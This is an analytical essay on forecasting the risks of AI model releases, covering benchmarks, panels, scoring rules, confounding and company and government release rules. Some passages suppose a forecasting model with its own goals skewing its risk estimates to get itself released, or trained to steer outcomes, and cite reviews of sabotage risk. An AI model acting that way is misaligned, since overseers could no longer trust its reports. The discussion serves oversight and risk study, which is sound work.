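The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system can do fairly well on ForecastBench by copying market prices, since forecasters see a recent price with each market question. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

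Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the entrants added to the price. ForecastBench adjusts each score on a market question by subtracting the market's own Brier score, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' result is

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

The figure for Cassi's system is −0.0220, but it comes from different questions. Dominus tested all 527 entrants with enough resolved questions, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. With that many tests, a few entrants would seem to beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none clearly did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test is slightly harsh because it uses a market price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. But even against the older price, three quarters of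 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecast that copied it.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this doesn't show that people are better than AI systems. But it matters for a release panel, which has no price to start from because nobody trades on whether a company's filter will prevent tax scams. Dominus reports how ForecastBench's own simple models did on the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 50, they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems do much more research than these models and would presumably lose less accuracy without a price, but a company should ask for their results on questions that have no market.

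Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score on that one question was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

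### Questions that the contests leave out

Most questions a company would ask before a launch are conditional, such as how likely a million-dollar scam is if it adds the filter. Astral Codex Ten, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still worse at this than top superforecasters. They hope to have a better measurement within months. Until then, a company can't know how good the 120 overnight forecasts are.

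Ideally, the company would have causal forecasts of the filter's effect. An AI system could approximate these by listing ten other circumstances that might matter, such as whether banks have tightened their checks, and forecasting the harm with and without the filter for each combination. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

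Checking such a forecast is difficult because a company can't launch the same model twice. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. If a city falls in 50 percent of the games without a wall and 30 percent of the games with one, the wall reduces the risk by 20 percentage points, which researchers can compare with the AI's prediction. A game is much simpler than a market full of fraudsters, but the experiment could still show whether systems that are good at ordinary forecasts do worse on causal questions, and by how much.

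Forecasts of rare harms are no easier to score when AI systems make them than when people do. ForecastBench contains many unlikely events, since about half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. But its scores are based on the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and for a catastrophe that difference could determine whether the system is released.

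The Metaculus Cup covers four months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge on these longer forecasts, although capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that telling a system to assume the views of someone who expects very fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views imply.

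### Language models in place of domain experts

A forecasting system replaces the superforecasters on a panel. In its cyber risk models, SaferAI used language models in place of the domain experts, mainly to save time.

In the ransomware scenario that human experts also assessed, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, such as the probability that an attacker would complete a given step. The two groups disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where the simulated experts often expected AI to make much less difference. The gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk grew when the researchers assumed more capable AI.

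The risk model multiplies these quantities together. If simulated experts estimate three of them at half the human experts' values, they will get a total one eighth as large, even if both groups agree on every probability.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and the humans disagreed widely about quantities. But the simulated experts' estimates were also less uncertain than the humans', particularly about highly capable AI, where evidence is scarcest. A company that relied on them could get a low estimate with a narrow range, the result most likely to give it false reassurance.

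There are few other comparisons. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which simulated panellists' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's. Agreement with experts is also a limited goal, because the experts may be wrong. And a model told to answer as a ransomware investigator hasn't handled last month's unreported cases, while that experience may be the main reason to invite the investigator.

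SaferAI's researchers had one human expert review all the simulated estimates of AI's effect and look for implausible ones. This seems a sensible minimum for a release panel, though a reviewer will notice an absurd number more easily than one that is too low by a factor of three.

### When a model estimates the risk of its own kind

A developer might prefer to use its own models as forecasters. It wouldn't have to send an unpublished red-team report to a start-up, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

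An AI forecaster may share the faults of the model whose release it is assessing. Suppose both models learned from the same text that banks stop most scam payments, and this is no longer true. The forecast will be too low, and if the company asks the new model to check it, that model will probably find nothing wrong. The company also trained both models, and may have unintentionally made them reassuring about its products. The worst case is a model that has acquired its own goals and would further them by being released, because its forecast would be useless when the risk was greatest.

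The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project Harford described that covers disasters of several sizes, uses AI models to forecast the risks of AI. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median forecast of 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050 for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. LEAP's experts had given 2 percent for 2050 on a similar question, so these models don't seem to understate the danger from AI in general.

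In *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute calls automated forecasting a supplement to human forecasts. All four models it used came from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), so a company that consulted only one model could have got an answer that varied fivefold depending on which it chose. The institute's case for trusting the forecasts rests partly on ForecastBench, which can't test a forecast for 2050 because its questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored.

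### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question used the exact wording of an earlier survey of AI researchers.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
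|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Mean | 16.2 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 0 to 70 percent | 3.5 to 15.8 percent |

Kauk says that the models' 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by how developers trained the models. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The answers have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Treating them as independent measurements would give their mean a standard error of 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that the risk is almost certainly between 9 and 11 percent.

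A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two of n forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about ten. Nobody has measured r for this question, since that would require knowing the true risk, and the narrow spread of the answers doesn't help, because an error that all the models share leaves the spread unchanged.

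Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Longer reasoning also widened the models' ranges, mostly by raising the upper end, but hardly changed their best estimates. The better models' estimates may partly reflect what AI can do. But newer models' estimates were also closer together than older models' were, which could mean that their training data overlap more. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

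A human panel can have the same problem. Forecasters already use AI for research, and Riviere treats his company's system as another professional whose view he considers. If all five panellists in the tax-letter case consult the same system before giving their first answers, their errors will be correlated and the median will look better supported than it is. The organiser can collect the private forecasts first and show the panel the AI's estimate only in the second round, along with everyone else's.

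## When the forecast influences the launch

A company asks a release panel for forecasts so that it can act on them. But proper scoring rules, the formulas that reward honest probabilities, rest on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper that stated this assumption openly. When a forecast helps to decide a launch, the assumption no longer holds, and even a well-calibrated panel can mislead the company.

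### When delay looks more dangerous than launch

A developer may delay a model because it has seen something alarming. Harm can then follow delayed launches more often than immediate ones, even if delaying reduces the risk. The table shows 200 invented releases. "Harm" here means that criminals advertise a working jailbreak within three months of the release.

| What the developer saw | Delayed | Harm after delay | Launched at once | Harm after immediate launch |
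|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming sign | 40 | 12 (30 percent) | 10 | 6 (60 percent) |
| No alarming sign | 20 | 1 (5 percent) | 130 | 13 (10 percent) |
| All releases | 60 | 13 (22 percent) | 140 | 19 (14 percent) |

Delay halved the risk in both groups. But the developers mostly delayed the models that were dangerous to begin with, so the bottom row makes delay look worse.

An outside forecaster who doesn't know what the developer saw should answer 22 percent for a delay and 14 percent for a launch. These are correct conditional forecasts and would score well. A company that took the gap for the effect of delaying would launch, and would double its risk. For a causal forecast, the forecaster has to weight each group by its share of all releases, which is a quarter for the alarming ones:

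Delay: 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5 = 11.25 percent

Launch: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5 percent

Statisticians call this problem confounding, and much of the debate about it in forecasting concerns decision markets. In a decision market, people bet on what will happen under each option, and the organiser cancels the bets on the options not chosen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 and later called government by them "futarchy". A 2015 post by Anders_H, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a market on whether a nuclear attack would follow Hillary Clinton's election. If Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both her chances and the risk of an attack, the price reflects his influence as well as any effect of her election. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, concludes that such prices deserve the same caution as any observational statistic.

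### Telling the panel what the company knows

Giving the panel the developer's private information fixes this problem. A panellist who knows about the alarming sign can use the first row of the table and answer 30 percent for a delay and 60 percent for a launch. Boeken and his co-authors show that forecasts made separately for each option have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the forecast, as long as nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome. The briefing therefore has to cover everything that might influence the decision, not only the red-team report.

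This doesn't work if the panel never learns the real reason for a delay. A chief executive may delay a release because of a bad feeling about the model or a call from a minister, and not write that down.

It also doesn't work from data alone if the company always delays when it is alarmed. The 60 percent in the table comes from ten developers who launched despite the sign. Without them, there would be nothing to compare the delays with. Epidemiologists use the term positivity for the requirement that some cases go each way. According to *Causal inference concepts applied to three observational studies*, nobody can estimate an effect without it unless they make untestable assumptions. Release panels nearly always have this problem, since no company has 200 comparable launches. Asking panellists to imagine that a coin toss decides the launch clarifies the question but doesn't supply the missing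 cases.

New information can also arrive between the forecast and the decision. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A is the better choice, but if everyone will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a bet on B is worth almost a dollar. This is because if B always lands tails, its price falls, and the organiser cancels its market and refunds the bets. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, people bid far more for B.

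Suppose that on Monday a panel thinks there is a 41 percent chance that a filter has a fatal flaw. A test on Thursday will reveal any such flaw, and the company plans to launch only if the filter passes. The correct forecast of harm given a launch is then close to zero. But if that forecast reassures the company so much that it skips the test and launches on Tuesday, it takes a 41 percent risk of launching with the flaw.

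In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in such cases, but thinks organisers can avoid these cases by deciding immediately after the forecast. If the company doesn't yet know when it will decide, it should treat waiting as a separate option. On Monday, the panel would then compare launching now, delaying now, and waiting for Thursday's result.

### The forecast that nobody can score

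Even a fully informed panel makes forecasts for options the company doesn't take, such as delaying GPT-4 further, and nobody can score those forecasts. A forecaster can therefore gain by lying.

Suppose a company must choose between launching now and delaying, and will pick whichever option has the lower reported chance of a jailbreak. A forecaster believes the chance is 30 percent after a delay and 95 percent after an immediate launch. The company will score only her forecast for the option it chooses, using the Brier score, where lower is better.

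| Report for delay | Report for launch | Company's choice | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent (honest) | 95 percent (honest) | Delay | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 99 percent (false) | 95 percent (honest) | Launch | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |

The lie improves her expected score by more than three quarters and leads the company to choose the worse launch. Nobody can detect the lie from the outcome, because her forecast for the option it chose was honest.

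She gains because a near-certain event is easier to forecast. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of p(1 − p), which is worst at 50 percent. If d is the chance of harm after a delay and l the chance after a launch, her gain from the lie is

d(1 − d) − l(1 − l) = (l − d)(d + l − 1)

When delay is safer, this is positive only if the two probabilities total more than 100 percent. For rare disasters they never do, because the safer option is also easier to predict. The danger comes from the common events, such as jailbreaks, that organisers use for quick scoring.

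A different decision rule can bring the problem back for rarer events. In the tax-letter case, suppose the launch manager would add the filter only if it lowered the risk by at least three percentage points. If a panellist believes the risk is 2 percent with the filter and 4 percent without it, and reports this honestly, the company launches without the filter and her expected score is 0.0384. If she reports 6 percent instead of 4, the company adds the filter and her expected score improves to 0.0196. This time the false report exaggerates the risk, and the company pays for a filter it would otherwise have left out.

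The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats good and bad outcomes symmetrically can ensure that the forecaster both steers the decision-maker to the best option and reports honestly on it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes another incentive to lie, in markets that reward people for correcting the previous forecast. In its example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market overrates solar but is right about wind. If a trader reports honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't correct the wind forecast. If she falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar and she is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

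### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Chen and colleagues also showed how to restore honesty. The company has to give every option some chance of being chosen, draw the option at random, and divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the option had. With a 90 percent chance of delay and a 10 percent chance of launch, the honest forecaster in the example expects

0.9 × (0.21/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475/0.1) = 0.2575

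The chances of the company choosing each option cancel out, so she expects the same total score as if it had tested both. If she reports 99 percent for the delay, her expected score for that option rises to 0.6861 and her total to 0.7336, no matter how the lie changes those chances. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

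A decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every forecast only if its decision rule leaves every option some chance of being chosen, even one that every forecaster expects to end badly. With a single expert, the same requirement holds with few exceptions.

Choosing which version to launch at random is hard to defend when a release could be dangerous. A 1 percent chance of launching the worse version might be tolerable if the harm is an advertised jailbreak. If the harm is an epidemic, the company would be exposing the public to that risk partly to keep its forecasters honest, and it couldn't justify this to the victims. The company might also ignore an unwelcome draw, and panellists who expect it to do so have the same reason to lie as they would without a draw. Small chances also make scores erratic, because a company that launches a version with a 1 percent chance of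 being chosen has to multiply the score by 100.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects more broadly that randomising can recover causal estimates only by breaking the link between forecasts and decisions. This seems too strong if only one decision in a hundred is made at random, but randomising more often does have a drawback. The company learns more, but it makes fewer decisions using what it has learned.

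### Where staged access might allow it

Randomising is easier to justify when the company would accept either option. Suppose it has approved a model for 200 vetted customers but can't serve them all at once. It could draw lots to decide which 100 get access in March and which 100 wait until May, after further work on the filter. It would then observe the results of both options and could score the forecast for each. The draw would also remove the confounding, because the company's private worries couldn't influence who went first.

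Hanson points out in *Decision Selection Bias* that randomly cancelling a planned change does less harm than randomly making a rejected one. He suggests rejecting at random about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted. A developer could likewise hold back one in 20 approved updates for a month, without ever releasing a model that failed its review. A commenter asked whether forecasts would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself. They probably would, because the other rejections still happen for a reason.

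With many customers, the company can also use a score that doesn't reward predictability. If n customers get the same option, a share q of them report abuse, and the forecast was f, Boeken and colleagues' version of the Brier score is

(q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in q. For a forecast of 5 percent and eight reports from 100 customers, the result is 0.0009 − 0.0007, or about 0.0002. An honest forecaster expects a result of zero whichever option the company chooses, so she gains nothing by steering it toward the more predictable one. The formula assumes that customers' outcomes are independent.

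That assumption may fail here, because a jailbreak found in March can spread to the May group. Vetted customers also reveal little about what anonymous fraudsters would do, and 100 customers are far too few to show a rare catastrophe. The company can cut off customers who use the model on its servers, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so a random release of weights would be as hard to defend as a random full launch.

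Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids randomising by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score depends on how much better she does than her rival, so an easy question helps neither of them. The company considers only the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely claims that a delay has a 99 percent chance of a good outcome and her rival honestly says 30 percent, the company delays and the liar can expect to lose badly. The method is risky if the rival is badly informed or the two collude, because the safety decision rests on the most reassuring forecast.

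### Paying the adviser for the outcome

A company could instead pay the adviser according to what happens rather than for accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, for a company that always follows the recommendation. They show that the payment has to work like a share in the company's project.

In the jailbreak example, the company might pay the adviser $10,000, minus $5,000 if criminals advertise a jailbreak and minus $1,000 if the company delays the launch. She expects $7,500 from recommending a delay and $5,250 from recommending a launch, so her interest matches the company's, provided that a delay is a fifth as bad for the company as a jailbreak. To learn how well she expects the project to go, the company can offer her more shares at rising prices. She will buy until the price exceeds what she thinks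 a share will pay.

The method reveals only her recommendation and the expected value of following it. A certain loss of $10 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost, and if the company values them equally, no such payment gives her a reason to say which one she foresees. An extra reward for getting the details right could tempt her to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution. If the company knows the minimum difference in value between its options, it can add an accuracy bonus smaller than that difference. In the example, her expected fees differ by $2,250, so a bonus of up to $2,000 wouldn't tempt her to recommend the launch.

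Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that no expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out betting against the company's shares. For an AI release, it is just as important that an adviser's payment falls as the harm to outsiders rises. Ordinary company stock doesn't ensure this, because a wave of tax scams could cost pensioners millions without moving the share price. But no adviser's fee is large enough to fall in proportion to the harm an epidemic would cause.

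### When a heeded warning looks wrong

If a panel warns that an AI model has a 40 percent chance of causing a major scam, and the company responds by strengthening its safeguards and no scam happens, the panel will seem to have exaggerated the risk. Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patients' blood pressure holds, and a later review finds that the model overestimated the risk.

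If a panel repeatedly forecasts a 40 percent risk and the company responds each time with safeguards that lower it to 10 percent, the panel's Brier score will average about 0.18. A rival who always forecasts 10 percent will average 0.09, which is better because lower scores indicate greater accuracy, even though he would have badly underestimated the risk of launching without the safeguards. A company that chose its next panel by these scores would replace the forecasters whose warnings it had acted on.

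Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast that leads to social distancing whenever it exceeds 50 percent. If a wave always comes without distancing and never comes with it, then a high forecast is followed by no wave and a low forecast is followed by one. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one that a wave is certain without distancing and one that there will be no wave with it.

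Even when a forecast would be accurate once reported, it may not get the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast influences the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 percent minus half of whatever the panel reports, because a higher forecast brings more precautions. A report of 20 percent would be exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the panel reported 27.5 percent instead, the true chance would fall to about 16 percent and the expected score would improve to 0.149, because the extra precautions make it easier to predict that no harm will occur. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

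The best protection is to record a forecast for each option before the decision. Suppose a panel forecasts a 40 percent chance of an incident within a year if the launch goes ahead as planned, and 10 percent with stronger safeguards. If the company adds the safeguards, only the 10 percent forecast can be tested, and a year without an incident counts in the panel's favour. The 40 percent forecast is not scored, which is fairer than counting it as a mistake but also lets false alarms go undetected. A panel that always gives these two forecasts will look good as long as the company always adds the safeguards.

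The company could test part of the warning with an intermediate indicator, such as the number of requests for fake official letters that the new filter blocks. Thousands of blocked requests would show that the threat was real, while only three would mean the panel probably overestimated the number of fraudsters. Better still, the company can test the release candidate in the laboratory with and without the safeguard, and score the panel's forecasts of both results. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses such proxies to separate the forecasters' scores from the decision, so the company needn't randomise its decision.

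Medical researchers can sometimes also check the forecast for the option not taken. *Prediction Under Interventions* does this for liver transplants by giving extra weight to patients who happened to follow the strategy in question, so that they represent all patients. The method requires many patients, including some who took each option for reasons the researchers have recorded. A developer that heeds every warning can't use it, because it has no cases in which it released a system despite a warning.

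### Panels paid a flat fee

Most panels on AI risk don't pay experts according to their scores on each question. LEAP's experts, for example, get a fixed yearly fee. Chen and colleagues note that a flat payment of $5 is technically a proper scoring rule, since lying earns nothing extra, but that it gives no incentive to be accurate. Flat-fee panellists work for other reasons, such as reputation and the hope of being asked again.

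If the organiser publishes average Brier scores or uses them to pick the next panel, forecasters again have a weak incentive to lie. The lie about the delay improves a forecaster's expected score by 0.16 on one question, but changes her average over 100 questions by less than 0.002. If the panel has five members and its median forecast decides, she often couldn't change the choice alone. She would also have to justify her 99 percent forecast convincingly in writing, and her colleagues would read it. Deliberate gaming of scores is therefore probably a minor risk for such panels.

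Panellists who care about the decision itself are a bigger concern. One may want AI development to slow down, while another may hope for consulting work from the company and be reluctant to delay its product. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that an expert with a stake in the decision has a reason to misreport, and proposes payments that compensate her when the decision goes against her. To set these payments, the company would need to know how much money a delay is worth to each panellist, which someone who fears a catastrophe could hardly say. It is more practical to appoint panellists for a fixed term, so that they can't lose the next job over one unwelcome forecast, and to have them declare their interests.

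Confounding does not depend on how forecasters are paid. An unpaid, honest panellist who doesn't know why the company might delay will still answer 22 and 14 percent. The problem of heeded warnings may even be worse for flat-fee panels, because a forecaster who depends on her reputation is hurt when her warning prevents a disaster and she looks alarmist as a result.

The results on incentives apply more directly to AI forecasters, because developers can train them to maximise a score. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote their paper with such systems in mind. If a developer trains a system only on past events, its answers can't change the outcomes, so training can't reward it for steering them. Training can reward steering if it also includes the results of launches that the system's own forecasts influenced.

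## Who decides on a release, and whether forecasts should bind

A panel of forecasters can estimate how likely a release is to cause harm, but it doesn't decide whether to launch. At the largest AI developers, the chief executive usually makes that decision. None of the main rules on releases requires a numerical probability of harm.

### The rules in force

Three of the most important company policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Two sets of public rules also apply to these companies. One is the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The other is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

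| Rules | Who decides on a release | Forecast required | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Whether a model in development will reach the highest capability level | Extra safeguards during development |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether AI progress will double in speed; whether rivals will soon catch up | Outside review in some cases; a delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
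| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Early warning that a model is nearing a dangerous capability | A response plan, and a safety case before general release |
| EU code | The company | Probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers; when the next risk tier will be reached | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 | The company | An assessment of catastrophic risk, with no set form | Publication, and fines for breaking its own framework |

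OpenAI already has something like a release panel. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges how much risk of severe harm would remain with the planned safeguards, and recommends whether to launch. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reject their advice. It can also decide without them, so the group can't block a decision by delaying.

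The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, has joined the board, and the OpenAI Foundation expects him to strengthen the committee's work. The structure below the board is less stable. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups.

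OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. In it, the company commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It doesn't specify what probability is acceptable. The first document defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the second covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A panel asked about the "risk of severe harm" would need to know which definition OpenAI meant.

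For each model it accepts, OpenAI also records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions could easily become forecasting questions. For example, if one condition were that criminals find a lasting jailbreak, a panel could estimate the chance of that happening within six months.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report every three to six months. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would impose much of the risk anyway. Each report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, though a company is unlikely to conclude that its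 own work fails this test. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Two of Anthropic's rules depend on forecasts. The first concerns models that cross a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if, among other things, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If Anthropic redacts important parts of a risk report on such a model, it must get an outside review. The second rule applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to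 a binding forecast, but Anthropic makes the forecast itself and nobody outside can check it.

Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The company sets alert thresholds in its tests to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, an internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate) before general release. The framework doesn't require the company to estimate the probability of harm.

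The European code contains the clearest duty to forecast. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can answer in words such as "unlikely". They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and aggregated forecasts. OpenAI's public framework doesn't include such a date, so outsiders can't score its estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

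California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't let it block a release. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Even so, a cautious lawyer would probably rather the company described a risk as "very low" than gave a figure such as 0.3 percent.

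### Mythos Preview and METR's reviews

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said its policy didn't require this restriction. The policy's thresholds cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, so a model can be very dangerous as a hacking tool without crossing any of them. The policy still allows Anthropic to hold back a model for other reasons.

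A binding rule based on those thresholds would have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decided against one. That is a good argument for leaving room for the developer's judgement. But the same freedom would have allowed Anthropic to release the model to everyone, and another developer might have done so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of LEAP's forecasters took the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict a release, while others argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary.

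Anthropic has also let METR review its risk assessments. The company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 review* (2026) that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version.

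In October 2026, METR published a more critical assessment, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the company's August report. METR's best guess was that the risk was "low", as Anthropic had rated it, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The rating described the situation in July, and the review came too late to affect any launch that summer.

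In November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. So a forecast has already triggered one of a developer's rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* had earlier called this threshold "very high", which may be another case of outsiders expecting slower progress than occurred.

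### The proposal for a government veto

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would take part of the release decision away from companies. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he proposed risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to develop the next one. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, not only before releasing it. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process.

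David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The first half of this objection depends on whom a law would cover. In June, Anthropic had proposed a similar framework, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover few start-ups. The second half is harder to answer. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them, so exempting small developers also leaves a gap.

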